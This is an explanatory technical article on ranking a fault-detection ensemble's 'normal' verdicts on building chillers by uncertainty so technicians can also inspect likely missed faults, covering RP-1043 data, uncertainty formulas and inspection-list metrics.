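# Using classifier disagreement to decide which machines a technician should inspect

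## Missed faults and the cases no technician sees

Fault-detection software uses sensor readings to classify each machine as "normal" or "fault", and a technician inspects the machines classified as "fault". A fault is any condition in which a machine doesn't work normally, such as a blocked pipe or a slow refrigerant leak, even if the machine keeps running. Building managers use such software on heating and cooling plant, and utilities use it on power lines and district heating.

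Technicians usually inspect only the machines that raise an alarm, so a fault that the software classifies as normal tends to remain until the machine breaks down or somebody complains. One proposed remedy is to train several classifiers (programs that learn from labelled examples to sort cases into categories) and have technicians also inspect the "normal" cases about which the classifiers are collectively least sure. How much this helps depends on which faults the software misses, and why.

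### From sensor readings to a verdict

A building chiller is a good example because the researchers who proposed the remedy tested it on one. A chiller cools water, most often for air conditioning. *Liquid-Chilling Systems*, from the American Society of Heating, Refrigerating and Air-Conditioning Engineers (ASHRAE), lists the basic parts of the common type, which include a compressor, an evaporator, a condenser and a device that controls the flow of refrigerant. Refrigerant boils in the evaporator and draws heat out of the water that goes to the building. The compressor then raises the refrigerant's pressure, and in the condenser the refrigerant turns back into liquid and gives up its heat to a second water circuit.

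In the 1990s, engineers on ASHRAE's research project RP-1043 ran a 316-kilowatt chiller in a laboratory, first in good order and then with deliberate faults. Researchers still use the recordings. *A Novel Fault Diagnosis Approach for Chillers* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2020) describes 64 quantities logged every ten seconds, 48 measured by sensors and 16 calculated. *Adaptive lift chiller units fault diagnosis model based on machine learning* (Guo, Tian and colleagues, 2025) notes that most of these respond only weakly to faults, and many studies use just 16 of the 64. Those 16 include the temperatures of the water entering and leaving the evaporator and condenser, the two water flows, the refrigerant's pressures and the compressor's power draw.

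A classifier takes the sixteen numbers for one moment, written x, and returns a single anomaly score, s(x). A higher score means a fault is more likely. To turn the score into a verdict, the operator needs a cut-off, called the detection threshold, τ. *Using Ensemble Classifiers to Detect Incipient Anomalies* (Jin, Tan and colleagues, 2020) defines the verdict as "fault" if s(x) > τ and "normal" otherwise. Scores often run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the default threshold, but 0.5 has no special significance for a chiller, and the choice of threshold matters a good deal.

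### Missed faults and false alarms

The verdict can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm, or false positive, is a normal case that the software calls a fault. A missed fault, or false negative, is a real fault that the software calls normal. Koitz-Hristov and Wotawa (2026), in *Choosing an energy-efficient software architecture for building system diagnostic support*, give the standard rates for building software:

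- false-positive rate = false alarms ÷ all normal cases
- false-negative rate = missed faults ÷ all real faults

The software's detection rate, or recall, is the share of real faults it catches, which equals one minus the false-negative rate. A false-negative rate of 40% means that the software misses 40% of real faults, not that 40% of its "normal" verdicts are wrong. Where real faults are rare, the share of wrong "normal" verdicts is far smaller.

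Suppose the software judges 1,000 cases, of which 50 are real faults and 950 are normal. The numbers below are invented, but any classifier with imperfect scores behaves roughly like this.

| Detection threshold | Faults caught | Missed faults | False alarms | False-negative rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 20 | 19 | 40% | 2% |
| 0.3 | 40 | 10 | 95 | 20% | 10% |
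| 0.1 | 48 | 2 | 380 | 4% | 40% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 halves the missed faults but adds 76 false alarms, each a wasted visit. Lowering it further to 0.1 finds eight more faults but adds another 285 false alarms. Changing the threshold cannot improve the miss rate and the false-alarm rate at once, because lowering it only changes verdicts from "normal" to "fault", and some of those machines will be healthy. Improving both requires a score that better separates faulty machines from healthy ones. A common practice, which comes from radar, is to set a tolerable false-alarm rate and accept the resulting miss rate.

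Published miss rates vary widely. Koitz-Hristov and Wotawa collected results for chillers and air-handling units (which condition and circulate a building's air). Random forests, which combine many decision trees, detected from 17% to 100% of faults, with an average of 69%. Rules written by experts detected 25% on average, with a false-positive rate of about 3%. The studies used different faults and data, so these figures are a poor guide to which method to choose, but they suggest that missing about a third of faults is not unusual.

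A false alarm leads to an unnecessary visit and occasionally the replacement of a working part, whereas a missed fault triggers no visit, so the fault remains. In Koitz-Hristov and Wotawa's energy model, the gross saving from the software is the detection rate multiplied by the energy that faults waste, so a 30% miss rate leaves 30% of the waste in place.

### Why mild faults are easy to miss and worth catching

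The RP-1043 engineers introduced each fault at four severity levels, from SL1, the mildest, to SL4, the most severe. For reduced water flow through the condenser, *A Novel Semi-Supervised Data-Driven Method for Chiller Fault Diagnosis with Unlabeled Data* (2020) reports a 10% cut at SL1 and a 40% cut at SL4. Normal flow was 270 gallons a minute, so the flow was 243 at SL1 and 162 at SL4. The engineers imitated fouling by plugging condenser tubes, and other faults by adding or removing refrigerant or by mixing nitrogen into it.

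An incipient fault is a fault at an early, mild stage, when its readings resemble normal operation. Jin and colleagues classify SL1 and SL2 as incipient and the two higher levels as severe.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2019) point out in *Detecting and Diagnosing Incipient Building Faults Using Uncertainty Information* that incipient faults are hard to detect partly because measurement noise or the machine's own controls can hide the symptoms. For example, a control loop that holds the chilled water at its set temperature also removes the temperature change that would have revealed the fault. When they compressed the chiller readings into two dimensions for plotting, SL1 cases often lay closer to the normal cases than to SL4 cases of the same fault. Leaks, overcharging and condenser fouling lay nearer to normal than reduced water flow did.

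The rest of the difficulty comes from training, because operators can rarely obtain labelled examples of every fault at every severity, and mild faults are the most likely to be missing. Jin and colleagues illustrate this with two-dimensional artificial data. Healthy cases fill a circle of radius 0.3, severe faults lie beyond radius 0.7, and the training data contain nothing in between. Any boundary that runs through the empty ring separates the training cases perfectly, so training does not favour a boundary close to the healthy cases. The neural network in the example learned a boundary somewhere in the ring and gave most intermediate cases a score very near 0 or 1, so it classified mild faults on the inner side as normal with high confidence.

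Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this weakness. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Study on a Fault Diagnosis Method for Heterogeneous Chiller Units*, built a model that classified 89% of test cases from a screw chiller correctly. For a 10% cut in condenser flow, its recall was 0.15. That figure rests on only 17 cases, and some of the errors may have been confusions with other faults. But of all the cases that the model called normal, only 62% really were. (The test data were rich in faults. In a working building most "normal" verdicts would be right, simply because most machines are healthy most of the time.)

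Guo and colleagues write that a minor fault has little effect at first but can grow into serious damage if nobody attends to it, so early repair saves downtime, energy and maintenance costs. Faults that degrade a chiller's performance without stopping it account for 42% of service calls, according to Feng and colleagues. Some buildings cannot do without cooling. Wang and colleagues give the example of data centres, where a chiller fault can lead to the loss of information on the servers.

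All this assumes that mild faults get worse, and the RP-1043 data can't show how fast. The engineers set each severity level by hand, so no fault in the data developed from one level to the next on its own. A slow leak will presumably continue, while a valve left partly closed might hold the flow 10% too low for years, wasting a little energy. Both are worth finding, but the leak is more urgent, and a mild reading alone does not show whether a fault will grow.

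### Who checks what

*Generalizing Fault Detection Against Domain Shifts Using Stratification-Aware Cross-Validation* (Tan, Jin and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual division of labour. The model screens all the cases, and nobody reviews those it labels "normal". Technicians or maintenance specialists inspect the machines it labels "fault" and repair them if they agree with the verdict.

This arrangement corrects false alarms but not missed faults. When a technician finds a healthy chiller, the operator can count the visit as a false alarm and raise the threshold if there are too many. No routine visit uncovers a missed fault, so an operator with an exact count of last year's false alarms may still have no idea how many faults the software missed. Researchers can calculate the miss rate for RP-1043 only because the engineers introduced the faults themselves.

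In *A Physically Informed Changepoint Score for Fault Prioritisation in District Heating*, Bugajski, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) studied household installations in Aalborg, Denmark, where fault reports carry the date the customer made contact. Faults often go unreported for weeks, and some are never reported, so the researchers did not treat their 874 cases without a report as fault-free. They also warn against training classifiers on report dates alone, because readings from before the report then count as normal even if the fault had already begun. Alarm-only inspection carries a similar risk, because if missed faults are labelled as normal operation in the next round of training data, the next model will learn to miss them too.

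The alternative keeps the alarms and adds a second list of cases to inspect. The operator trains an ensemble, meaning several classifiers for the same task, and makes its members differ, for instance by training each on a different random part of the data. The members' combined output gives the verdict. In the example with the empty ring, the members would place their boundaries at different distances from the healthy cases and so would disagree on many of the mild faults in between. A formula then ranks the "normal" verdicts by how uncertain the ensemble is, and a technician inspects the cases at the top, called uncertain negatives, along with the alarms. The length of the list depends on the review share, the fraction of "normal" verdicts that technicians can inspect. In the invented example, at a threshold of 0.5, 20 of the 951 "normal" verdicts are missed faults, so a technician who picked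 cases at random would find about one fault in every 48 visits. The ranking has to find faults at a much higher rate than that to justify the extra work.

### Where the idea came from

The scheme comes from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, that worked with partners in Singapore on faults in commercial buildings. It began with the 2019 paper by Jin and colleagues, who used Monte Carlo dropout instead of training separate classifiers. This technique, from the machine-learning researchers Gal and Ghahramani, switches off random parts of one neural network each time it processes a case. Repeated runs on the same readings then give different answers, and the spread of the answers serves as a measure of uncertainty. *Augmenting Monte Carlo Dropout Classification Models with Unsupervised Learning Tasks* (2019) followed later that year and used the same chiller data.

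The group published several related papers in the summer of 2020. In *Are Ensemble Classifiers Powerful Enough*, Jin, Tan and colleagues (2020) used ensembles of separately trained classifiers to look for chiller faults of intermediate severity. In *Exploiting Uncertainties from Ensemble Learners to Improve Decision-Making in Healthcare AI*, Tan, Jin and colleagues (2020) described the inspection scheme for diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes. Two papers in August then applied the scheme to machines, one focusing on incipient faults and the other on faults absent from the training data.

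Retinopathy, an eye disease, is much like chiller faults in that doctors grade it in steps from none to proliferative, early cases are easy to mistake for healthy ones, and early treatment can prevent severe consequences. As with chillers, if a screening programme refers only its positive cases to a doctor, no doctor will review the patients it wrongly clears. The medical version of the scheme adds a second human reviewer, who decides when the first disagrees with the software about a positive case.

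Part of the idea appeared first in medicine. In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) used dropout to measure a network's uncertainty about retinopathy and studied referring uncertain cases for further examination. They compared this to an unsure physician consulting a more experienced colleague. The Berkeley group's 2020 papers on machine faults cite their work.

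## How an ensemble's uncertainty is measured

An ensemble helps find missed faults only if its members sometimes give different outputs for the same machine. Five copies of one classifier, trained identically, would all make the same mistakes. The formula used to rank the "normal" verdicts also matters, because common formulas can rank the same two machines in opposite orders.

### Making the members differ

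Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregation, trains each member of an ensemble on a random set of cases (sample bagging) or measurements (feature bagging). With feature bagging, one member might use the condenser temperatures and the power draw while another uses the evaporator temperatures and the water flows. Jin and colleagues used sample bagging on the RP-1043 chiller data, with ensembles of 5, 10, 15 and 25 members, each made up entirely of decision trees or entirely of neural networks. In their study of intermediate-severity faults, they tried both forms of bagging.

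Neural networks trained on the same data can differ because training starts from random weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed in 2017, consists of several networks of the same design that start from different weights and receive the training cases in a different order. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, attribute its success to the many separate solutions that fit the training data well. Networks that start from different weights tend to reach different solutions, so they can agree on familiar cases and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Ensembles commonly have five networks, and each additional network helps less. In benchmarks, deep ensembles have consistently given better uncertainty estimates than the alternatives, though their advantage shrinks once each network's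 own confidence is accurate.

Tan and colleagues could not use a deep ensemble for retinopathy because they did not manage to train their networks from random weights. Instead, they started every network from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. To make the networks differ, they mixed two network designs and varied the training images, the image resolution and the length of training. They call the result a stacking ensemble. Stacking usually means training another model to combine the members' outputs, but they use the word for any ensemble of mixed models.

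Leyva-Vazquez, Rumbaut Rangel and colleagues (2026), in *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection*, used a much broader mixture of classifiers to find faults in bearings, the parts that support a rotating shaft. They combined a random forest, XGBoost (which adds decision trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones) and logistic regression (which separates the classes with straight boundaries). Their results also show that mixing classifiers can lower accuracy. At a shaft speed absent from the training data, logistic regression classified 58% of cases correctly, XGBoost 41% and the random forest 30%. The equal-weight average of all three classified 41% correctly, 17 percentage points below logistic regression alone.

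Some methods run one network repeatedly instead of training several models. Monte Carlo dropout, which the Berkeley group used in 2019, changes the network slightly on each run. Test-time augmentation changes the input instead, for example by cropping, flipping or brightening an image. For a chiller, the equivalent would presumably be small random changes to the readings, about as large as the sensors' error.

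Dropout saves computation, but according to Gillis and Trappenberg, the thinned networks it produces all stay close to one trained solution. Their outputs are therefore similar, and the spread understates the uncertainty, especially far from the training data. The spread also depends on the dropout rate, which developers often choose for other reasons. Other shortcuts have the same weakness. Snapshot ensembles save one network at several points during its training, and the saved versions usually belong to the same solution. BatchEnsemble gives each member a small adjustment to a shared set of weights, and in recent tests, its members behaved almost identically.

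Jalayer, Jalayer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Learning Models for Fault Diagnosis of a Rotating Machinery*, compared dropout, deep ensembles of four networks, and a Bayesian neural network on vibration recordings from bearings. A Bayesian neural network learns a range of plausible values for each weight and draws new ones for every run. The deep ensembles were best at flagging both unseen faults and noisy recordings, although every method did poorly when the added noise was slight. The ensembles were also faster in use, needing only four runs per case, while dropout needed at least ten for stable results.

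Training still takes the most computing, since training five networks takes five times as much as training one. Tan and colleagues argue that the difference is smaller in practice because developers already train many models while searching for a good design and settings, and they can keep several of these instead of only the best.

### Putting the scores on one scale

Averaging makes sense only if a given score means the same thing from every member. Some detectors, such as autoencoders, have no upper limit on their scores. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress and rebuild normal readings, and its anomaly score is the size of the rebuilding error. If an autoencoder's scores run from 0 to 40 and another member's from 0 to 1, the autoencoder almost entirely determines the average. The operator has to rescale the scores first, a step that Jin and colleagues discuss as normalisation.

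Scores between 0 and 1 can still differ in meaning. A member is well calibrated if about 80% of the cases it scores at 0.8 are real faults, and likewise for other scores. An overconfident member gives scores too close to 0 or 1, so it has too much influence on the average and exaggerates the spread. One remedy is temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a single number before converting them to probabilities. Developers choose that number using data held back from training. Gillis and Trappenberg caution that the correction applies to data of the same kind as the held-back data, and a calibrated network can still be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar machine. Jin and colleagues assumed that poor calibration had little effect on their ensembles, but this assumption is weak for decision trees because a fully grown tree often gives only scores of 0 and 1.

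In hard voting, each member outputs 0 for "normal" or 1 for "fault", while in soft voting it outputs a score between 0 and 1. Hard voting avoids most of the scaling problem, but it treats scores of 0.49 and 0.01 as the same answer. Both 2020 papers focus on soft voting.

### Measures based on the average

Take two invented cases, each with outputs from five members, and a detection threshold of 0.5.

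| | Members' outputs | Average | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.40, 0.42, 0.38, 0.41, 0.39 | 0.40 | normal |
| Case B | 0.05, 0.05, 0.90, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.23 | normal |

In case A, all five members give a fault nearly the same middling score. In case B, four members give it a score near zero and the fifth gives it 0.90. A technician who inspects only machines that trigger an alarm would skip both.

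The average score, or MEAN, measures how close the average output ȳ lies to the threshold τ:

MEAN = 1 − |ȳ − τ|

The 1 only keeps the result positive. Case A scores 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 and case B scores 1 − 0.27 = 0.73, so MEAN ranks case A as more uncertain. Among "normal" verdicts, the average never exceeds the threshold, so ranking them by MEAN is the same as ranking them by ȳ. A technician who works down that list inspects the same machines that a lower threshold would have flagged.

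Entropy, a quantity from information theory, measures how unpredictable an outcome is:

H(ȳ) = −[ȳ log₂ ȳ + (1 − ȳ) log₂ (1 − ȳ)]

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. It is 0 when ȳ is 0 or 1 and highest, at 1 bit, when ȳ is 0.5. Case A has 0.97 bits and case B 0.78, the same order as before. Jin and colleagues point out that entropy and MEAN always rank cases identically when the threshold is 0.5. For "normal" verdicts alone, the rankings match at any threshold up to 0.5, because both scores then rise with ȳ. Above 0.5 they can differ. With a threshold of 0.7, an average of 0.65 is more uncertain than one of 0.50 under MEAN, but less uncertain under entropy. Entropy has the practical advantage of working before anyone has chosen a threshold.

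Both formulas use only ȳ, so they don't reflect how widely the members' scores are spread around it. Five members that all output 0.23 would get the same MEAN and entropy as case B, where one member output 0.90.

Some systems average the members' logits, log(y/(1 − y)), instead of their probabilities, and Gillis and Trappenberg note that this shifts the ensemble's confidence. For case B, it gives a probability of 0.15 instead of 0.23, because the logit of 0.05 (−2.9) is farther from zero than the logit of 0.90 (+2.2). A warning from only one member therefore counts for less when the other members are very confident.

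### Measures of disagreement

The variance, or VAR, measures how widely the K members' outputs y₁, y₂, …, y_K spread around their average:

VAR = [(y₁ − ȳ)² + (y₂ − ȳ)² + … + (y_K − ȳ)²] ÷ (K − 1)

The papers by Jin and colleagues and by Tan and colleagues print this formula without the squares. That must be a slip, because deviations from an average always add up to zero, so the formula would give zero for every case. In case B, three of the deviations are −0.18 and the other two are +0.67 and −0.13, which add up to 0. The squares of all five add up to 0.563, and dividing by 4 gives a variance of about 0.14. Case A's variance is only 0.00025. VAR therefore ranks case B far above case A, the reverse of the order that MEAN gives.

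VAR does not measure doubt that all members share. If all five output 0.5, the variance is zero, the lowest possible uncertainty, even though the ensemble has no basis for choosing either verdict. MEAN gives the same case its highest possible score. VAR is also sensitive to a single member. In case B, the output of 0.90 accounts for 80% of the sum of squared deviations, whether that member has detected a real fault or is badly trained.

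When every ensemble member outputs a hard vote of 0 or 1, the variance of the votes equals ȳ(1 − ȳ) × K/(K − 1), where ȳ is the average vote and K is the number of members. The variance therefore adds no information beyond the average, and MEAN and VAR put the "normal" verdicts in the same order at any threshold up to 0.5. At these thresholds, the two measures can produce different orders only if the members output graded scores.

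In their study of intermediate-severity faults, Jin and colleagues proposed a score called MEAN-STD, which adds the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) to the average output for a fault. Case A then scores 0.40 + 0.02 = 0.42, and case B scores 0.23 + 0.38 = 0.61. With the threshold still at 0.5, case B would now raise an alarm. The researchers gave the standard deviation a weight of 1 for simplicity, though other weights are possible. They found that MEAN-STD detected faults about as well as the plain average and was better at identifying which fault was present.

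The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For member k and the ensemble average it is

D(yₖ ‖ ȳ) = yₖ log₂ (yₖ/ȳ) + (1 − yₖ) log₂ ((1 − yₖ)/(1 − ȳ))

and the uncertainty score is the average of this quantity over all K members. (The 2020 papers shorten this formula too far as well. Their written-out version leaves out the second term, which belongs to the "normal" class, and the division by K.) Case A scores 0.0006 bits and case B 0.42. Like the variance, the KL score is zero whenever the members' outputs are identical, so it also misses shared doubt.

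KL and VAR usually give similar rankings. When the members' outputs are close together, the KL score is approximately the average squared deviation divided by 2ȳ(1 − ȳ), up to a constant that depends on the unit. Even for the widely spread outputs of case B, the approximation gives 0.46 bits, close to the exact 0.42. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) uses a similar expansion to explain why variance works as a stand-in for more elaborate measures. But the divisor is small when ȳ is near 0 or 1, so KL gives a given spread more weight among confident verdicts than among hesitant ones. This could help in finding missed faults, many of which have low average scores.

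Other versions compare the members with one another instead of with their average. Gillis and Trappenberg describe a pairwise KL score that responds strongly to disagreement but can grow without limit if one member gives a class a probability close to zero. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each of two members with the midpoint between them, and always lies between 0 and 1 bit. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of members, but this hardly matters for an ensemble of five.

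The simplest measure counts votes. Vote disagreement is the share of members whose own verdict differs from the ensemble's:

vote disagreement = 1 − (number of members that agree with the ensemble) ÷ K

This measure is 0 for case A and 0.2 for case B. It doesn't use the size of the scores, so a narrow vote counts the same as a confident one. An ensemble of five can also produce only a handful of values, so many cases tie.

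| Measure | Case A | Case B | All five output 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEAN | 0.90 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Entropy (bits) | 0.97 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| VAR | 0.00025 | 0.14 | 0 |
| KL (bits) | 0.0006 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Vote disagreement | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues first tried the KL score on their bearing data, but switched to votes because the score did not rise steadily with the error rate. With four classes, it also counted disagreement about classes that did not affect the final verdict. They then looked at the half of the test cases with the lowest entropy, which a system based on the average would treat as the safest. Among these cases, the error rate was 28% when all three members agreed and 64% when they did not.

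That gap is large, but it doesn't prove that vote disagreement is worth using as a separate measure. Once the researchers controlled for entropy and the two highest class probabilities, vote disagreement had almost no remaining linear relationship with error. The test was also extreme, using recordings from only four files at an unfamiliar shaft speed, where the ensemble was wrong more often than right. The ensemble classified most of the healthy recordings as faulty, so many of its errors were false alarms. In the chiller tests of Jin and colleagues, which directly concern missed faults, MEAN did better than VAR.

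### Ambiguous data and missing knowledge

A case can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data, for example when a sensor is noisy or a leak is so small that its readings overlap with those of a healthy machine. Collecting more readings of the same kind doesn't remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, typically because the training data contained nothing like the case. More varied data would reduce it.

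*Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues, 2025) describes software that predicts what a sensor should read and raises an alarm if the real reading is too far off. When the data are noisy, the software requires a larger gap to raise an alarm. When epistemic uncertainty is high, it gives no diagnosis and marks the case as out of range.

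A standard identity splits the entropy of an ensemble's average into two parts that correspond roughly to these two reasons:

H(ȳ) = average of H(yₖ) + average of D(yₖ ‖ ȳ)

Both averages are taken over the members. The first term on the right is the within-member part, which is the average entropy of the members' individual outputs. The second is the between-member part, which equals the KL score defined above. Many papers call it mutual information.

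The identity has a short proof. For each member, H(yₖ) + D(yₖ ‖ ȳ) simplifies to −[yₖ log₂ ȳ + (1 − yₖ) log₂ (1 − ȳ)], because the terms containing log₂ yₖ and log₂ (1 − yₖ) cancel. Because yₖ now appears only as a multiplier, averaging over all members replaces it with ȳ, which gives the formula for H(ȳ).

For the two cases, the split is:

| | Total entropy | Within members | Between members |
|---|---|---|---|
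| Case A | 0.971 | 0.970 | 0.001 |
| Case B | 0.778 | 0.359 | 0.419 |

Nearly all of case A's entropy lies within the members, and more than half of case B's lies between them. Total entropy alone would not show this difference. It is 1 bit when every member outputs 0.5, with all of it within the members, and also 1 bit when half the members output 0 and half output 1, with all of it between them. *JUCAL* (2026) makes the same distinction and adjusts the two parts separately, which allows for ensembles that are overconfident in one respect but not the other. Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues called their entropy measure "aleatoric" in an earlier version of their paper, but withdrew the label because total entropy already includes the disagreement between members.

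An ensemble that predicts a quantity, as Mohammadi and colleagues' does, can use a similar split. Each member predicts an average μₖ and a variance σₖ². The average of the σₖ² estimates the uncertainty due to noise, and the variance of the μₖ estimates the uncertainty due to missing knowledge. In a demonstration, they trained ten networks on noisy values of x³ for x between −2 and 2 and tested them from −3 to 3. The noise estimate accounted for the uncertainty inside the training range, and the spread between the networks' predictions grew outside it.

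The correspondence is only rough, because each part is computed from the members' own outputs, which can be wrong. In the example of the empty ring between healthy cases and severe faults, suppose every member happens to place its boundary near the outer edge. All of them then give the mild faults inside the ring a score close to 0, so both parts of the entropy are also close to 0, even though much about the ring is unknown.

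Whether a case is ambiguous also depends on the equipment. A small leak may be impossible to tell from normal operation with sixteen measurements but easy with a seventeenth. Gillis and Trappenberg therefore describe the split as a modelling convention, not a property of the data.

### How well the two parts separate

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, questioned whether the two terms in the split measure what their names suggest and whether the two kinds of uncertainty should add up to a total. One of their objections, as Gillis and Trappenberg summarise it, is that when members give vague but different answers, the between-member part stays small despite real disagreement.

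In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that people usually want to know how much uncertainty would remain after unlimited further data. The within-member part only estimates this from the data available now, and the estimate can be very inaccurate. They also argue that the right measure depends on the decision at hand. Variance suits decisions where the loss is the squared error of a prediction, and entropy suits those where the loss is the logarithmic error of a probability.

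Applied to maintenance, their argument favours the average. If a missed fault costs a fixed amount, the expected cost of leaving a machine alone is that amount times the probability of a fault. A well-calibrated ensemble estimates that probability by its average, ȳ, so the spread around ȳ is irrelevant to the decision about a single visit. Disagreement is useful only if the average is unreliable for some machines, as one would expect for faults that were missing from the training data.

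The most direct evidence on whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be measured separately is the correlation between their estimates. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, cites a large 2024 benchmark in which the rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.8 to 0.999, depending on the method. (A rank correlation of 1 means that both estimates put the cases in the same order.) The aleatoric estimates were about as good as the epistemic ones at recognising unfamiliar inputs, although in theory that is the role of epistemic uncertainty. If the same held for machine readings, a list of the most uncertain cases would contain mostly the same machines whichever estimate the operator used.

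*Not Just How Much, But Where* disputes part of this interpretation. The two kinds of uncertainty may really occur together, for example if the most ambiguous cases are also the rarest in the training data. Accurate estimates would then be correlated too, so a high correlation alone does not show that the separation has failed. This is a fair point about chillers, where mild faults are both hard to distinguish from normal operation and likely to be missing from the training data. It doesn't explain why the aleatoric estimates are so useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs, though the same overlap could also cause that.

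Another response is to stop deriving both estimates from the same outputs. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains one part of a model to predict the model's avoidable errors and another to learn where human labellers disagree. Across five benchmarks, this greatly reduced the correlation between the two estimates without making the predictions worse. Fault detection would need a substitute for labeller disagreement, since a chiller recording usually has only one label.

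Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) showed mathematically, in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, that small ensembles have a further problem. If all five members of an ensemble give fully confident scores of 0 or 1, the within-member part is zero and the average can only be a multiple of 0.2. The total entropy therefore jumps from 0 to 0.72 bits when one member disagrees, with no possible value in between. A slight disagreement can occur only if at least one member is less than fully confident, so the two parts are not independent. For an ensemble of K members, this constraint applies when the within-member part is below 1/K bits, or 0.2 bits for five members. Many verdicts on healthy machines probably fall in that range.

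Christensen and colleagues also show that a small ensemble underestimates the between-member part on average. For the variance, dividing by K − 1 instead of K corrects the equivalent error. This correction doesn't change the rankings as long as every case has the same number of members. No single factor corrects the error for entropy, so they used an approximate correction that leaves out one member at a time.

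In experiments on small images, the between-member share of total uncertainty grew with the number of members and shrank with network size, to about 20% for the largest networks. Those networks were nevertheless more accurate and better at recognising unfamiliar images. A drop in disagreement after upgrading to a larger model therefore doesn't show that the model has less left to learn.

Researchers still use the between-member part despite these problems. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) accepts that the two kinds of uncertainty often cannot be cleanly separated, but uses the between-member part anyway, citing its record in detecting misclassified and unfamiliar inputs and in choosing which new examples to label. A score can be useful for ranking cases even if it doesn't measure exactly what its name suggests.

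Errors that all the members share are harder to detect. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, tested 17 methods on 13 datasets with real inputs and artificial outputs, which let them calculate the true uncertainty. The tasks involved predicting quantities, not classes. Most of the methods tracked how widely the plausible answers spread but missed how far the model's own prediction lay from the centre of that spread. A model too simple for its task can be wrong in the same way on every run, and its measured uncertainty can still be low. If all five members of an ensemble give both a faulty chiller and a healthy one a score of 0.02, no formula based on those scores can distinguish the two machines.

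## From uncertainty score to inspection list

An uncertainty score ranks the "normal" verdicts. The operator still has to decide which cases raise an alarm, how far down the list technicians should inspect, and whether the extra visits are worth the money.

### The routing procedure

Jin and colleagues use two cut-offs, one on the average score and one on the uncertainty score. The operator sets both using development data, labelled cases reserved for choosing settings.

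1. Choose a tolerable false-alarm rate q. Set the detection threshold τ so that a share q of the healthy development cases score above it. With 1,000 healthy cases and q = 2%, τ is the 21st-highest score, which leaves 20 healthy cases above it.
2. Run the ensemble on new cases. Send every case with an average score above τ to a technician as an alarm.
3. Compute the uncertainty score u for each remaining case. All of these have the verdict "normal".
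4. Send the most uncertain ones to a technician as well. The review share θ determines the second cut-off, ũ: on the development data, a share θ of the "normal" verdicts must have u > ũ.
5. Leave the other machines alone.

Step 1 uses only healthy cases, which most operators have plenty of, but those cases must actually be healthy. If ten of the 1,000 were unnoticed faults with high scores, they would fill ten of the twenty places above τ, and the threshold would be too high. The true false-alarm rate would be about 1%, and the software would miss more faults than it had to.

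A fixed cut-off for uncertainty doesn't guarantee a fixed workload. In a heat wave unlike anything in the development data, 15% of the "normal" verdicts might exceed the cut-off ũ rather than 5%. An operator with few technicians can instead rank a week's verdicts by uncertainty and list the top 5% for inspection, although a fault may then wait several days before it reaches the list.

*RobustDefect-LLM* (2026), a study of surface defects in manufacturing, shows what can happen without a review share. The software sent a case to a person if the most likely class had a probability below 0.90 or led the next class by less than 0.10. These rules sent 237 cases (88%) to review, and only two of them were errors. Both errors were among the 14 cases with a confidence below 0.60, so in hindsight a review share of about 5% would have caught them. *UACR* (2026), a system for industrial inspection, by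 contrast, sets its cut-off to fit a fixed number of second looks. It sends cases near the detection threshold to a larger AI model rather than a person.

### What the list finds

Two ratios describe how good an inspection list is:

- false-negative precision = missed faults on the list ÷ all cases on the list
- false-negative recall = missed faults on the list ÷ all missed faults

Jin and colleagues introduced false-negative precision because a list can recover more faults simply by being longer. A list of every "normal" verdict would be useless, even though it would recover all the missed faults. They mention the recall version but report the number of faults still missed instead.

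As an invented example, suppose the software screens 10,000 cases, of which 200 are faulty. It catches 140 of the faults and misses 60. The false-alarm rate is 2%, so 196 of the 9,800 healthy cases also raise an alarm. The remaining 9,664 cases get a "normal" verdict. With a review share of 5%, technicians inspect 483 of these, and the false-negative precision is 8%.

| | Faulty | Healthy | Total |
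|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 140 | 196 | 336 |
| Uncertain negatives | 39 | 444 | 483 |
| Other "normal" verdicts | 21 | 9,160 | 9,181 |
| All cases | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The list contains about 39 of the 60 missed faults, a recall of 65%. A random sample of 483 "normal" verdicts would contain about three, so the ranking is very good, even though 444 of the 483 visits are to healthy machines. The list's precision is 8%, and a perfect ranking would reach only 12%, because there are only 60 faults to find.

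A technician who recognises 80% of the faults on the list finds 31 of the 39. Jin and colleagues counted every missed fault on the list as corrected, which amounts to assuming a perfect technician. (How well real technicians do is a separate question, and the same technician would presumably overlook some of the faults behind the alarms too.)

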